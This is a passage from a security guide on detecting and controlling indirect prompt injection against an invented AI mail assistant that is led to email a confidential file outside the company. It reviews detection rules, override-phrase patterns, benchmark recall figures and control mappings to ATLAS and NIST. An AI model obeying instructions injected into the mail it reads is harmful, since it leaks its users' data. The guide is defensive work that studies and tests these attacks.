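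The rule's tag, T0086, stands for exfiltration through an agent's tools, which is the last step in the mail assistant's first scenario. But the rule relies on a new process starting, and the assistant starts none, so the rule cannot detect that theft. A company that matched rules to techniques by tag alone would still mark the technique as covered. The mapping should therefore link each rule to the implementations of a technique that it has detected.

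Tags also reflect the rule writer's judgement, and they change. Elastic's rule *GenAI Process Connection to Unusual Domain* had the tag T0086 in version 5, but by version 7 Elastic had replaced that tag with AML.T0072. Only the newer tag has the prefix "AML.", so an automated search for one format will miss the other.

Elastic justifies the encoding rule by claiming that legitimate AI programs rarely encode data before connecting to a network, but this may not hold for coding agents. CraftedSignal (2026), summarising an analysis by the security company Sophos, reports that agents such as Claude Code and Cursor set off existing detection rules on Windows computers because they behave in ways that resemble an attack, such as accessing credentials and obfuscating commands. A company with many developers should run the encoding rule silently for a while before turning on alerts.

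### Watching for changes to settings

The third rule, the simplest, fires whenever someone successfully deletes or updates a guardrail, or changes the guardrail configuration that an organisation enforces on all its accounts. Elastic tags it with T1562.001, ATT&CK's long-standing technique for disabling security tools, but with no ATLAS equivalent, so a team that searches its rules only by ATLAS tag won't find it.

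The query doesn't compare the old settings with the new ones, so an engineer who makes a guardrail stricter sets off the same alert as an attacker who weakens it. The analyst has to read the request to see which policies changed and check whether anyone approved the change. Elastic also advises looking for model calls made around the same time and for earlier requests that list the guardrails, since an attacker may need to find them first.

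Such a crude condition produces a manageable number of alerts because few companies change their guardrails more than a few times a week. Elastic suggests exempting the engineers who routinely make changes. This removes most of the false alerts, but it also removes alerts about an attacker who has stolen one of those engineers' accounts. Exempting only changes with a matching entry in the company's change records would be safer.

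### Writing rules from a lab's logs

These rules look for behaviour that their writers expect from attackers. Splunk, another log-analysis company, instead ran attacks in a lab and wrote rules from the resulting logs. The lab ran llama3.2, an open model, on Ollama, a program for running models locally. It also included a server that offered tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. Promptfoo supplied the attacks.

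Getting usable logs was half of the challenge, according to the post. Ollama wrote unstructured text, gave enough detail only in its debugging mode and usually left out the prompts. The engineer installed a particular version of Ollama to capture the prompts, then wrote scripts to turn the logs into structured records. This allowed him to write four detections:

| Attack | ATLAS tag | Condition |
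|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | AML.T0051 | Within ten minutes, any suspicious word, phrase or character, an encoding error, or more than 20 requests for an answer |
| Running up the victim's computing costs | AML.T0034 | More than five log lines of the same type in an hour about processor, memory or computing use |
| The same, through the tool server | None given | More than five timeouts of at least 30 seconds within five minutes |
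| Denial of service | AML.T0029 | More than 20 network events in a minute, or a smaller number of forced disconnections or shutdowns |

The first condition is far too broad for a live system. Any one of its suspicious words or characters triggers it, and these include "system" and square and curly brackets, so a programmer who pastes code into the chat would set it off. The alert then lists every address that was active during those ten minutes, so the analyst can't tell who sent the text. The second detection counts references to computing resources in the log, and that count may have little to do with how much anyone uses.

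Splunk doesn't report how many attacks its rules detected or how many false alerts they raised, so its post mainly demonstrates a method. The method is worth copying because it starts by checking what the logs contain, and Splunk found that they held no prompts. The next step would be to run the same rules on a week of ordinary use, which the lab did not do.

### A shared format with tests inside each rule

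Agent Threat Rules, which Adam Lin maintains, tries to make text patterns portable. According to the project's documentation, *agent-threat-rules*, each rule is a short file containing an identifier, a severity, the field to search, one or more patterns and references to catalogues such as ATLAS. The project also provides software that converts the rules into queries for Splunk and Elastic. Matching needs neither a model nor a network connection, according to the documentation for ADK, an agent-building toolkit with a plugin for the rules.

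Each rule file includes test examples, some that must trigger the rule and some that must not. An experimental rule needs at least one of each, and a stable rule needs five. The project's sample rule looks for a familiar phrase that tells a model to disregard its instructions. Its harmless example asks the reader to ignore a typo in an earlier message, which is a sensible test because it shares a key word with the attack. Agent Threat Rules' Python program, *pyATR*, runs every rule's tests with one command and fails if any result is wrong.

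Built-in tests are a good idea, and any company could adopt them for its own rules. They catch mistakes such as a mistyped pattern or a later edit that breaks a rule. But five examples are too few to measure recall well. By the same Wilson interval used for the mail assistant's results, five detections out of five are compatible with a true recall as low as 57%. The person who wrote the pattern also usually supplies the examples. Lin told Help Net Security that every rule in *Agent Threat Rules* had passed its own tests, even though the set as a whole detected nothing in two of the larger benchmarks.

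The format allows quick responses. In May 2026, a Microsoft coding agent proposed tests for two new vulnerabilities in Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's toolkit for building agents, and the project published two rules just over two hours later. The rules matched two of the four test cases.

Help Net Security reports that Microsoft, Cisco, the security company Gen Digital and MISP, a platform for sharing threat information, have merged the rules into their tools, although adopters add themselves to the project's list. This shows that the rules are easy to integrate, but it is weak evidence that they detect much, since adopters give up little by adding a free set of patterns. In *Agent Threat Rules*, a funding request, Lin describes building the project alone in 60 days with the help of AI tools, which means that few other people have reviewed the work.

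### Coverage of 91.8%

The project claims to cover 78 of the 85 techniques (91.8%) in SAFE-MCP, a catalogue of attacks on systems that use MCP. This figure appears to count the techniques for which at least one rule exists, rather than measure how often the rules detect attacks.

The history of the coverage score supports this reading. An earlier release of the Agent Threat Rules documentation lists 91.8% for version 0.4, which had 71 rules. By June 2026 there were 652 rules and the score was still 91.8%, even though adding so many rules must have changed what the set detects.

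The claim is also narrow, because Agent Threat Rules' *SAFE-MCP Gap Analysis* describes the 78 techniques as threats that the rules catch in a tool server's source code before the server runs. Finding a malicious tool before installation is useful, but a blue team watching a live assistant needs to know what the rules detect in its logs. The analysis attributes the seven gaps to attacks that need other defences, such as network protection or image and audio analysis.

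### What the recall figures measure

The project deserves credit for publishing its bad results along with its good ones. The May figures are in the documentation cited above, and the June figures in a later copy from Agent Threat Rules.

| Test set | Examples | Recall, May 2026 | Recall, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak, jailbreaks found in the wild | 650 | 98.0% | 97.2% |
| HackAPrompt | 4,780 | 66.0% | 69.6% |
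| PINT-format collection | 850 | 63.2% | 63.6% |
| garak, all 23 probe families | 3,475 | 38.5% | 38.3% |
| JailbreakBench | 100 | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| PromptBench | 3,280 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PromptInject | 1,080 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Some of the low figures come from benchmarks that are a poor test of the rules. JailbreakBench, HarmBench and AdvBench test whether a model refuses harmful requests, such as helping to make a weapon. When such a request is made plainly, it contains no trick for a pattern to recognise. PromptBench tests whether typos, synonyms and similar changes make a model worse at ordinary tasks, so most of its examples would not be attacks on a mail assistant.

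The rules' failure to match any of PromptInject's 1,080 examples is harder to excuse. Those examples try to override an application's original instructions, which the project's largest group of rules is meant to detect. Yet the project groups PromptInject with PromptBench as a set of academic paraphrases that patterns can't match. The result points either to a serious gap in the rules or to a fault in how the project assembled the test. The project publishes its measurement files, and the one for PromptInject is the first to check before relying on the rules.

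The explanation for the result on the wider garak set is only partly convincing. According to the project's documentation, its patterns deliberately leave out some probe families, including encoded text, but the same documentation lists encoded text among the things its prompt-injection rules catch. A user who reads that list would expect better than 38%.

The best figure, 97.1% recall on garak's in-the-wild jailbreaks, is probably too high. The project reported it with version 2.2, which added many rules specifically for garak's probes. Testing a rule on the examples it was written from shows that the pattern works, but not how the rule will handle new jailbreaks. In June, recall on the 650 examples fell by 0.8 points, or about five examples, because the project retired one rule written for a single variant of a well-known jailbreak. This suggests that at least some rules recognise particular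 prompts more than a general method.

The rules' 99.1% match rate on 4,957 conversations in which people tried to get harmful answers from an Anthropic model also looks suspiciously high. By the project's own reasoning, patterns should do badly on these conversations, as they do on AdvBench. Perhaps the conversations label each speaker's turn and a rule matches the labels. If so, it would also match harmless conversations in the same format.

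The collections in the middle of the table are the most informative for the mail assistant. HackAPrompt comes from a competition in which people tried to hijack models, and the PINT-format collection mixes attacks with harmless text. The rules detect about two thirds of the attacks in each. Adding rules has helped only slightly on the PINT-format collection. *The Collapse of Trust* (2026), the project's preprint, reports 61.4% with 113 rules, and the current set has nearly six times as many rules but scores only 2.2 points higher.

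The remaining attacks are mostly ones that patterns detect poorly. Agent Threat Rules' *Data, benchmarks, and honest limitations* lists paraphrases, other languages and attacks spread over several messages as weaknesses. The mail assistant's eight implementations include text in another language and fragments spread over two emails. They also include text in an image, which a pattern can't match without extra software.

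The project reports 100% precision and a 0.0% false-positive rate for most of these sets. These scores don't show how well the rules work, because the sets contain only attacks and a rule that fired on every text would score the same. The project acknowledges that the false-positive rate is undefined in such cases and records it as zero.

Since version 3.5, the project has also published false-positive rates, measured on about 65,000 harmless examples. By default, every rule except the retired ones is active, and about 9% of the harmless examples trigger an alert. A stricter setting, which uses only the most mature rules and adds a second check, reduces this to about 0.24% but also detects fewer attacks. The June recall figures, including the 97.2%, appear to come from the default setting, which has the false-positive rate of about 9%.

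### Why rare attacks make false alerts matter

Whether 0.24% is low depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose, in another invented example, that a large company's staff open 100,000 assistant sessions a day and five of them contain an attack. With *a* attacks and *h* harmless sessions, a rule with recall *r* and false-positive rate *f* has this precision:

precision = *ra* / (*ra* + *fh*)

Among 100,000 cases that include 5 attacks, a text rule with 80% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate detects 0.8 × 5 = 4 attacks and raises 0.001 × 99,995, or about 100, false alerts. A sequence rule with 60% recall and a 0.002% false-positive rate detects 3 attacks and raises about 2 false alerts.

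| Result per day | Text rule | Sequence rule |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks detected | 4 | 3 |
| Attacks missed | 1 | 2 |
| False alerts | About 100 | 2 |
| Precision | About 4% | 60% |
| Analysts' time at 15 minutes per alert | 26 hours | 1 hour 15 minutes |

The text rule correctly classifies 99.9% of harmless sessions and 80% of attacks, but 96% of its alerts are false because harmless sessions outnumber attacks 20,000 to 1. Analysts who open 25 alerts to find one real attack will soon start closing them unread, and the rule's effective recall will then be much lower than 80%.

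The sequence rule is the better source of alerts, although it misses one more attack a day than the text rule, and that attack could cause a large loss. The company can keep the text rule without sending its alerts to analysts. It could use text-rule matches to move sequence alerts up the queue, or search them weekly for patterns such as the same email reaching many employees.

At this volume, the stricter setting of Agent Threat Rules would produce about 240 false alerts a day and the default setting about 9,000, if ordinary sessions resembled the project's harmless examples. Some sessions would probably trigger false alerts more often, such as those that process a security team's own mail, which is full of quoted attacks.

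A small test can't establish that a rule's false-positive rate is low enough. If a rule raises no false alerts in *n* harmless sessions, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at the 95% confidence level. With 400 harmless sessions, that upper limit is 0.75%, which would allow 750 false alerts a day at a volume of 100,000 harmless sessions a day. Lowering the limit to 0.002% takes 150,000 harmless sessions with no false alerts.

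The practical solution is to run the rule silently on old logs. Thirty days of this company's traffic contain three million sessions, and a rule with a 0.002% false-positive rate would raise about 60 false alerts in them. That is enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 25%. Someone has to review all 60, plus the roughly 90 real attacks the rule would flag at 60% recall. At 15 minutes each, that takes nearly five working days.

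### Rewriting the mail assistant's rule

In this invented case, the blue team begins with the 27 thefts that its first draft missed and sorts them by cause. Most have one of two causes. In some, the assistant pasted the file's text into the message, but the rule looked only for attachments. In others, the employee asked for the summary in one session and continued in another, so reading the mail and sending the file had different session identifiers.

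Both are easy to fix, but the wider rule also matches more ordinary work. For example, an employee may ask the assistant to answer a customer's email and include the price list. The assistant then reads outside mail, finds a file and sends it to an outside address, just as it does in the attack. The two cases differ in what the employee asked for, so the new rule has to take the request into account.

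| Field | Second draft of the rule (invented) |
|---|---|
| Source | The assistant's tool calls and the employee's requests, matched with the mail server's log by message identifier |
| Condition | The assistant reads mail from outside, retrieves a file, then sends an outside address the file or a long passage from it, and the employee had not asked it to send anything |
| Time window | One hour for the same employee, across sessions; checked whenever the assistant sends mail |
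| Tags | AML.T0051.001, AML.T0085.001, AML.T0086 |
| Known false positives | Requests worded so vaguely that the rule does not recognise them as requests to send something |

The last part of the condition creates a new gap. If the employee asks the assistant to reply to the outsider's email, that counts as a request to send something, so the rule misses a theft inside the reply. The team could close the gap by having the rule ignore a message only if the employee named the file, but this would produce more false alerts. It should use the results from old logs to decide.

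The exercise has already produced most of the test cases. The rule should fire on the 51 thefts with usable logs but not on the 140 attempts that the guardrail blocked or the model ignored, because no file left the company in those attempts. The 140 attempts are especially useful because they contain the same emails as the thefts, so a rule that fires on them is reacting to the email rather than the theft. The team also tests the rule on ordinary sessions, including the one with the price list.

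The rule may fit these 51 cases too closely, just as the garak figures may reflect rules written for garak. To check for this, the blue team can write the rule using six of the eight implementations and test it on the other two. If it does much worse on those two, it probably depends on details of the emails it was built on. The team should then look for a more general condition and set aside a different pair for testing, since it has already seen the first pair.

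Replaying stored logs is quick and needs no red team, but it doesn't test whether a live alert would reach anyone. So the last test is a fresh attack on the test copy, with the rule switched on and an analyst watching for the alert. An alert can also come too late. Elastic's rule for repeated violations runs every ten minutes, while the mail assistant sent the dummy file eight seconds after the employee asked for a summary. The second draft runs on every outgoing email and should raise an alert within seconds, but the file will already be in the outsider's mailbox by then.

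## Linking techniques to security controls

The mail assistant's detection rule fires only after the file has left, so an alert can help an analyst investigate and perhaps stop the next theft. Preventing the first theft requires a control that acts before the assistant calls `send_mail`. The mapping therefore needs both security controls and detection rules for each technique.

### Four jobs for a control

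A control can do one or more of four jobs, shown here with invented examples from the mail assistant:

- *Prevent:* the mail server refuses to send the assistant's mail to an unknown address.
- *Limit:* the assistant can open only one project's folder, so an outsider who hijacks it can't reach the rest.
- *Detect:* the log shows which file left and who received it.
- *Help recover:* an administrator cuts off the assistant's access and changes any passwords in the stolen file.

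A security control's role depends on the attack technique. Limiting who an AI assistant can email can prevent data theft by email, but it does nothing about the prompt injection, and a hijacked assistant could still give an employee a false summary.

Recovery works much better for some losses than for others. The company can change a stolen password in minutes, which makes the outsider's copy useless. It can't do the same for a stolen contract, so protecting confidential documents depends much more on prevention.

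The *Mitigation Catalog*, a list of defences for AI agents, sorts them into slightly different types: preventive, detective, corrective and deterrent. MITRE also suggests that logging may discourage attackers who want to stay hidden. A purple-team exercise can't test this, because the red team has permission to attack and nothing to fear from being logged.

### How ATLAS links mitigations to techniques

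Version 2026.07 of ATLAS has 37 mitigations, two more than EC-Council counted, probably because MITRE added two in late July. Each entry includes a description of the mitigation, the stages of a system's life when it applies, and one or more categories (policy, AI engineering or ordinary cybersecurity). A separate list links mitigations to techniques, with a one-line reason for each link.

For theft through an agent's tools (AML.T0086), the last step in the mail assistant's first scenario, the links include these eight:

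| Mitigation | MITRE's reason, in short |
|---|---|
| AI Telemetry Logging (AML.M0024) | Helps detect malicious tool calls |
| Permissions for privileged agents (AML.M0026), single-user agents (AML.M0027) and shared tools (AML.M0028) | Limit what an attacker can do with a hijacked agent |
| Human In-the-Loop for AI Agent Actions (AML.M0029) | Prevents tools from running without approval |
| Restrict AI Agent Tool Invocation on Untrusted Data (AML.M0030) | Prevents injected instructions from calling tools |
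| Segmentation of AI Agent Components (AML.M0032); Input and Output Validation for AI Agent Components (AML.M0033) | Prevent an attacker from using tools to compromise sensitive data sources |

All eight links have the type "mitigates", although logging alone does not stop an attack. A team that counts links would give equal credit to a control that logs an attack and one that blocks it, so it should read the reason given for each link and record in the mapping what the control does.

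A control may stop a technique even if MITRE doesn't link the two. MITRE links human approval and the restriction on untrusted data to theft through tools, but not to Collection through AI Agent Tools (AML.T0085.001), which covers the assistant's file search. That search is also a tool call, so freezing the tools after the assistant reads outside mail would stop it too. Similarly, MITRE links safety training for models (AML.M0022) to the general entry for prompt injection but not to the indirect sub-technique. A team should therefore also check the links for the parent technique and the neighbouring steps.

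A link also does not show that a control will work. The entry for single-user agents advises against giving an agent permissions that its user lacks. The mail assistant meets this condition, but the theft still succeeded because the employee was allowed to open the file. The entry also calls for least privilege, meaning only the access that a task requires. The assistant falls well short of that, but someone who checked only the first condition could mark the mitigation as done.

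One of the two newest mitigations is AI red teaming itself (AML.M0035). MITRE sensibly advises giving each finding an owner, retesting the corrected system, and using successful attacks to improve detection, which is close to purple teaming. But an exercise doesn't stop an attacker, so if the teams listed it as a control, the company would get credit for looking for a weakness it might not have fixed.

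### From ATLAS to NIST's catalogue

Auditors and customers often want to see controls from an established catalogue. A common choice is NIST's SP 800-53, which US federal agencies use. Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE-AI*, a report from MITRE, connect ATLAS to that catalogue. They work within NIST's Risk Management Framework, a seven-step procedure for securing federal systems, and change three of the steps:

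1. *Prepare.* The organisation brings in AI specialists, reconsiders how much AI risk it will accept, adds AI threats to its risk assessment, and checks whether the controls its systems share still suit AI.
2. *Select.* The system's owners choose controls for the AI threats, adapt them, assign them to parts of the system and describe them in the system security plan.
3. *Assess.* Assessors plan their questions, check the controls and report failures. The owners fix what they can, the assessors check those controls again, and a plan of action covers the findings.

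To choose controls, the team considers each threat against four parts of the system: the environment (infrastructure and network), the AI platform (the application and its software), the AI model and the AI data. For each threat, the report describes the concern, lists controls under the parts where they apply, and states the *residual risk*, meaning the risk that remains once the controls are in place.

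Kressel and colleagues identify 100 existing SP 800-53 controls as potentially "AI-affected", meaning that they may need a different description or extra questions when a system contains AI. Session termination is one example. Logging a user out of an ordinary application usually ends the work done for that user, but an agent may keep working. The assessor therefore asks how the system stops AI components from processing after the session ends.

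Some of the 100 controls are in none of NIST's baselines, the default sets for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. A company that implements only its baseline will therefore not have human review of information flows, the control that most resembles approval before sending.

A *common* control is one that many systems share, such as a company-wide login. Controls on AI services are usually *hybrid*, because the service provider implements one part and the customer the rest. If the mail assistant uses a rented model, the provider might log requests to the model while the company logs the tool calls. The security plan has to state this division exactly, or each side may assume the other is keeping the log.

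### Indirect prompt injection in SAFE-AI

The report's appendix lists six controls for indirect prompt injection, all assigned to the AI platform. The control names and numbers below come from the report, and the right-hand column applies them to the invented assistant. The report's AC-06 is NIST's AC-6, and its AC-04-09 is NIST's AC-4(9).

| Control | Possible use in the mail assistant |
|---|---|
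| AC-06, Least Privilege | Give the assistant only the files and tools that the task needs |
| AU-06, Audit Record Review, Analysis, and Reporting | Have someone review the tool calls |
| CM-05, Access Restrictions for Change | Let only authorised staff change the system prompt, tools or guardrail |
| SI-03, Malicious Code Protection | Scan attachments, though an injected instruction may contain no code |
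| SI-04, System Monitoring | Run the detection rule |
| SI-10, Information Input Validation | Check outside text before it reaches the model |

None of these controls directly restricts where the assistant can send mail or requires a person to approve it. Information flow enforcement (AC-04) is the natural control for restricting destinations, and its enhancement for human reviews (AC-04-09) is the natural one for requiring approval. The report lists AC-04 under disclosure of sensitive information, and AC-04-09 under software robots that handle routine office tasks. For "excessive agency", Kressel and colleagues advise human approval for all actions, but the controls they list there don't include human review. A team that looked up only indirect prompt injection would miss both AC-04 and AC-04-09.

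The assignment to the platform follows from the report's definitions. "AI data" means data for training and tuning a model, which excludes the emails and documents that the assistant reads during ordinary work. The four parts therefore don't suit an agent well when its main weakness is the text it retrieves.

The report also dates from April 2025, before MITRE added most of the agent techniques to ATLAS. It has no entry for collecting or stealing data through an agent's tools, and it lists AML.T0053 under its old name, LLM Plugin Compromise. A team can still use the appendix but has to add the scenario's two later steps on its own.

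Kressel and colleagues acknowledge that the six controls leave residual risk, because an injection can come from any source the company doesn't control, and a prompt may exploit an unknown flaw without looking malicious.

The assessment includes interview questions with sample answers. Under least privilege, the assessor asks what keeps a language model from having too much autonomy. Under audit review, the assessor asks what records the platform produces when someone accesses sensitive information. The sample answer on human review is that the organisation enforces it, with blanks for the processes and conditions it applies to.

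The owner of the mail assistant could fill in every blank truthfully and still lose the file. However, these interviews are only a supplement, because NIST's ordinary assessment methods also include examining documents and testing controls. A purple-team result can serve as test evidence if the teams record which control they tested and how.

### What the other frameworks are for

NIST, the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA, an industry body) and the security practitioners Lenny Zeltser and Sounil Yu have produced other frameworks for securing AI. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense also maps ATT&CK to several control catalogues. The frameworks serve different purposes, and most don't link controls to particular attacks.

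| Framework | Purpose | Status | Link to attack techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS mitigations | Suggest defences against attacks on AI | Regular releases | Direct, to ATLAS |
| SAFE-AI | Select and assess SP 800-53 controls for AI systems | Published April 2025 | Direct, to older ATLAS entries |
| Center for Threat-Informed Defense mappings | Connect control catalogues to known attacker behaviour | Updated over time | Direct, to ATT&CK |
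| NIST control overlays for AI systems | Adapt SP 800-53 to particular uses of AI | In development | Not part of NIST's definition of an overlay |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) | Apply NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI | Preliminary draft, December 2025 | Left to the user |
| CSA AI Controls Matrix | Set control objectives for AI services | Published July 2025 | Broad threat categories; techniques left to the user |
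| AI Defense Matrix | Find gaps and assign owners | Available online | Left to the user |

NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls, enhancements and guidance, made by tailoring a baseline. The planned overlays cover generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. NIST intended to release them one at a time, with the first public draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. But in February 2026 it had not yet released that draft and was still collecting comments on an outline for predictive AI. The mail assistant would need the single-agent overlay, so a company with such an assistant shouldn't wait for NIST before choosing its controls.

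The Cyber AI Profile covers protecting AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI, so only part of it concerns the mail assistant. It organises desired results under the Cybersecurity Framework's six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. This is useful for a security programme, but a red team can't tell which attack to run from a desired result such as "the organisation monitors its systems".

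The AI Defense Matrix uses the same six functions as columns and eight kinds of AI asset as rows. In *Making Sense of Security for AI*, Zeltser advises teams to check whether they have any process or technology for each cell, starting with the "govern" column. The "Runtime AI Data" row includes prompts and retrieved content, so the outsider's email belongs there. An entry in that row's "protect" cell would show that the company has some protection, but not whether it has protection against indirect prompt injection.

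*A Threat-Informed Community is Necessary for Defense to Function* (Sundar, 2026) reports that the Center for Threat-Informed Defense mapped attacker behaviour to the CSA's Cloud Controls Matrix in January 2026. That matrix is the CSA's older catalogue for cloud services, separate from its similarly named AI Controls Matrix. The Center's mapping would help with the stolen login in the second scenario. Sundar's plan for 2026 was to update the mappings to ATT&CK v18, so techniques from later versions may be missing.

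A company rarely needs all of these. It can keep the control catalogue its auditors already use, take technique names from ATLAS, and use one of the broader frameworks to check for gaps. SP 800-53 is a convenient catalogue for the mail assistant because SAFE-AI already links some techniques to controls in that catalogue.

### Six controls for the mail assistant

The control identifiers in the next table are real, but the choices of controls and the tests are invented. AU-02 covers which events the system logs, AU-03 covers what each log entry contains, and AC-12 covers session termination.

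| Control | Job | Identifiers | Evidence that it works | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on recipients | Prevent | AC-04; AML.M0033 | The mail server refuses the assistant's mail to an unlisted address and logs the refusal | Any text from the file reaches an unlisted address, even as a copy or forwarded message |
| Approval before sending | Prevent | AC-04-09; AML.M0029 | The server holds each outside message until the employee has seen its recipient and content and approved it | A message leaves without approval, or employees approve thefts |
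| Least privilege on files | Limit | AC-06; AML.M0027 | A search finds the files for the task and nothing outside that folder | The assistant retrieves the dummy file from another folder |
| Separation of untrusted text | Prevent | SI-10 (nearest match); AML.M0030 | After reading outside mail, the assistant can't search or send until the employee confirms | A search or send call runs without confirmation |
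| Logging | Detect | AU-02, AU-03; AML.M0024 | The blue team can identify the email, file and recipient in every theft | A theft leaves no usable log |
| Revoking access | Limit, help recover | AC-12; AML.M0027 | An administrator revokes access in the middle of a task, and the next tool call fails | A tool call succeeds after the revocation |

The exercise has already disproved one of these. The company logs tool calls, but nine of the 60 thefts left no usable log, so it can't claim that its logging covers this attack.

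It also exposed a flaw in a control that hasn't been built yet. In the first version of the mapping, this control required approval for any attachment sent to an outside address. But the assistant sometimes pasted the file's text into the message instead, which would have bypassed approval. The new row therefore covers the whole message.

Approval can also fail because the person giving it isn't paying attention. An employee who approves forty harmless messages a day may approve the forty-first without reading it. MITRE recognises the burden of extra approvals and advises matching the amount of review to the possible consequences. To test this control properly, the red team needs employees who don't know which requests are attacks, because a tester who knows that the next message contains the dummy file will reject it.

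A weak version of separating untrusted text only marks the text and tells the model to treat it as data. The version in the table is stronger because ordinary software blocks the tool calls, whatever the model outputs. This stronger version also interrupts legitimate work, such as answering a customer's email with a price list, so the company should measure how often employees have to confirm harmless actions.

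SP 800-53 has no exact match for this control. SI-20, "Tainting", covers planting data that reveals when information has left the organisation, which is closer to the exercise's dummy file. A team that chose the control by its title would wrongly pick SI-20, because programmers use "tainting" to mean tracking untrusted input through a system.

Testing whether revoking access works requires precise timing. The administrator revokes the assistant's access after it finds the file but before it emails the file, and the blue team checks whether `send_mail` fails. An assistant with a temporary access key may keep working until the key expires, even if its account appears disabled. In the real attack, the assistant sent the email only three seconds after the search, so revocation would mostly protect files it had not yet sent.

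### Testing one control at a time

If the guardrail blocks an email, that attempt doesn't test any of the later controls. In the invented exercise, the assistant sent the file in only 60 of the 200 attempts, so the exercise would have tested a new limit on recipients only 60 times. Even if the limit had stopped all 60, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 5% at the 95% confidence level, assuming independent runs.

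The teams can get more evidence by testing each control with the others switched off in the test copy. To test the limit on recipients, a tester can start at the last step of the scenario, without any injection. Afterwards, the teams switch all the controls on and run the whole attack, because controls can interfere with each other. For example, a redaction filter might hide the recipient's address from the employee who has to approve the message.

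The number of times a red team should repeat a test depends on how the control makes its decision. A mail server that compares an address with a list should give the same result every time, so the red team will learn more from trying 20 different routes, such as the copy field, a forwarding rule or a mailbox at an approved supplier, than from sending 20 identical messages. To test a control that relies on a model's judgement, the red team needs both many routes and many repetitions.

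The exercise's safety measures can also make a control appear to work when it hasn't. The test mail server holds all mail except messages to the red team's mailbox. If the assistant tries another outside address and nothing arrives, the server may have held the message without the control blocking it. The teams should find the refusal in the control's log before crediting the control.

### Claimed controls and tested controls

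The main objection to all these links is that they don't show a control's strength or configuration. Two companies could both list "AC-04, limit on recipients" against theft through an agent's tools, even if one enforces a list of approved addresses on its mail server and the other asks the model in its system prompt to write only to known customers. Their rows would look the same, but an outsider would find the second company much easier to rob.

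In its mappings of cloud providers' security features, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense rates each feature's ability to protect against, detect or respond to a technique as minimal, partial or significant. These ratings help somewhat, because they distinguish a feature that addresses the whole technique from one that addresses a small part of it. But they describe what the feature can do, and a customer may have configured it badly or never turned it on.

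In a study of 144 detection rules for Windows logs, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense concluded that linking rules to ATT&CK doesn't by itself show how deep or how good the coverage is. There is no reason to expect links between controls and ATLAS to be more informative, particularly when most of them consist of one line of explanation.

The mapping should therefore state what kind of evidence supports each control:

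- *Claimed:* a framework links the control to the technique, or the owner says that it is in place.
- *Inspected:* someone has checked the live configuration.
- *Tested:* the red team attacked the control, and the mapping gives the result, date, version and implementations.

The labels "tested" and "claimed" describe the evidence about a control, so a tested control can still be a bad one. The mail assistant's logging is labelled tested even though it failed in nine thefts. The assistant's limit on recipients stays labelled claimed until somebody attacks it, however strong the design looks.

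A test result also applies only to the routes the red team tried. Suppose the mail server blocks mail to the red team's mailbox but allows mail to an approved supplier's address. An outsider who has broken into the supplier's account can still receive the file. The row should record that the control stopped mail to unlisted addresses but failed against a compromised supplier, because a single "pass" or "fail" would hide which route remains open.

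## Measuring how much is covered

The mapping now has a result for every implementation, rule and control that the teams have tested. The teams need that detail, but whoever pays for the next exercise will probably just ask how much of the attack the company can detect. Security teams usually answer with a coloured grid.

### The green grid

A coverage grid has one cell for each technique in ATT&CK or ATLAS. The cell turns green when at least one detection rule has that technique's tag. In the grids that the software company TeskaLabs (2026) publishes for its rule library, darker green means more rules and grey means none. MITRE's *Analytic Coverage Comparison* (2024) counts the rules for each technique in four public collections.

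A program can build these grids just by reading the tags, and they help a team find techniques that nobody has written a rule for. A green cell shows only that someone intended to detect the technique. The rule may catch just one implementation, or raise so many false alerts that analysts have muted it.

Some rules can't fire at all. Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Enterprise SIEMs Miss 79% of MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* cites an estimate by CardinalOps, which sells software for managing detection rules, that 13% of companies' rules will never trigger because of faults such as misconfigured data sources and missing log fields. CardinalOps has an interest in a high figure, but such faults are easy to introduce. If the mail assistant's developers had left tool arguments out of the log, the draft rule would have had no recipient to check, but its tags would still have turned three cells green.

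Shading a technique darker when it has more rules doesn't help much either, because a blue team could write ten rules about attachments sent to outside addresses and still miss every file that the assistant pasted into a message. Agent Threat Rules has the same problem on a larger scale. It covers 91.8% of one catalogue but has 38% recall on garak's full set of attacks.

### Four rule sets compared

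The best evidence on tag-based coverage comes from conventional security and doesn't cover attacks on AI. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024) compared the detection rules of three commercial products with Sigma, a public collection of rules in a shared format. It used the rules as they stood in October 2022 and the 191 techniques in version 11 of ATT&CK, leaving out sub-techniques.

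| Rule set | Rules with ATT&CK tags | Techniques with at least one rule |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon Black | 867 | 105 (55%) |
| Splunk | 911 | 100 (52%) |
| Elastic | 473 | 92 (48%) |
| Sigma | 2,195 | 151 (79%) |

Splunk had nearly twice as many rules as Elastic but covered only eight more techniques. Many rules target the same few techniques, and Carbon Black had 142 rules for just one technique.

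Coverage also depends on which rules are counted. When Virkud and colleagues counted only rules that the vendor rated high risk or above, Splunk's coverage fell to 25% and Elastic's to 26%. Carbon Black publishes severity scores instead of risk scores, and its high-severity rules still covered 46%. Analysts usually deal with high-rated alerts first, so the lower figures probably better reflect what they would act on.

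No commercial product had a rule for 53 of the techniques. The researchers read MITRE's description of each one to work out why, and a technique could have more than one reason. For 21, the known detection methods work badly, often because they raise too many false alerts. Thirteen target systems that these products don't monitor, and eight happen on other organisations' platforms, such as when an attacker reads a company's social media pages. A vendor that tried to cover every technique would have to add a lot of bad rules. A team's own grid should therefore have a separate colour for techniques it can't reasonably detect, so that nobody mistakes them for unfinished work.

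### When products disagree about the label

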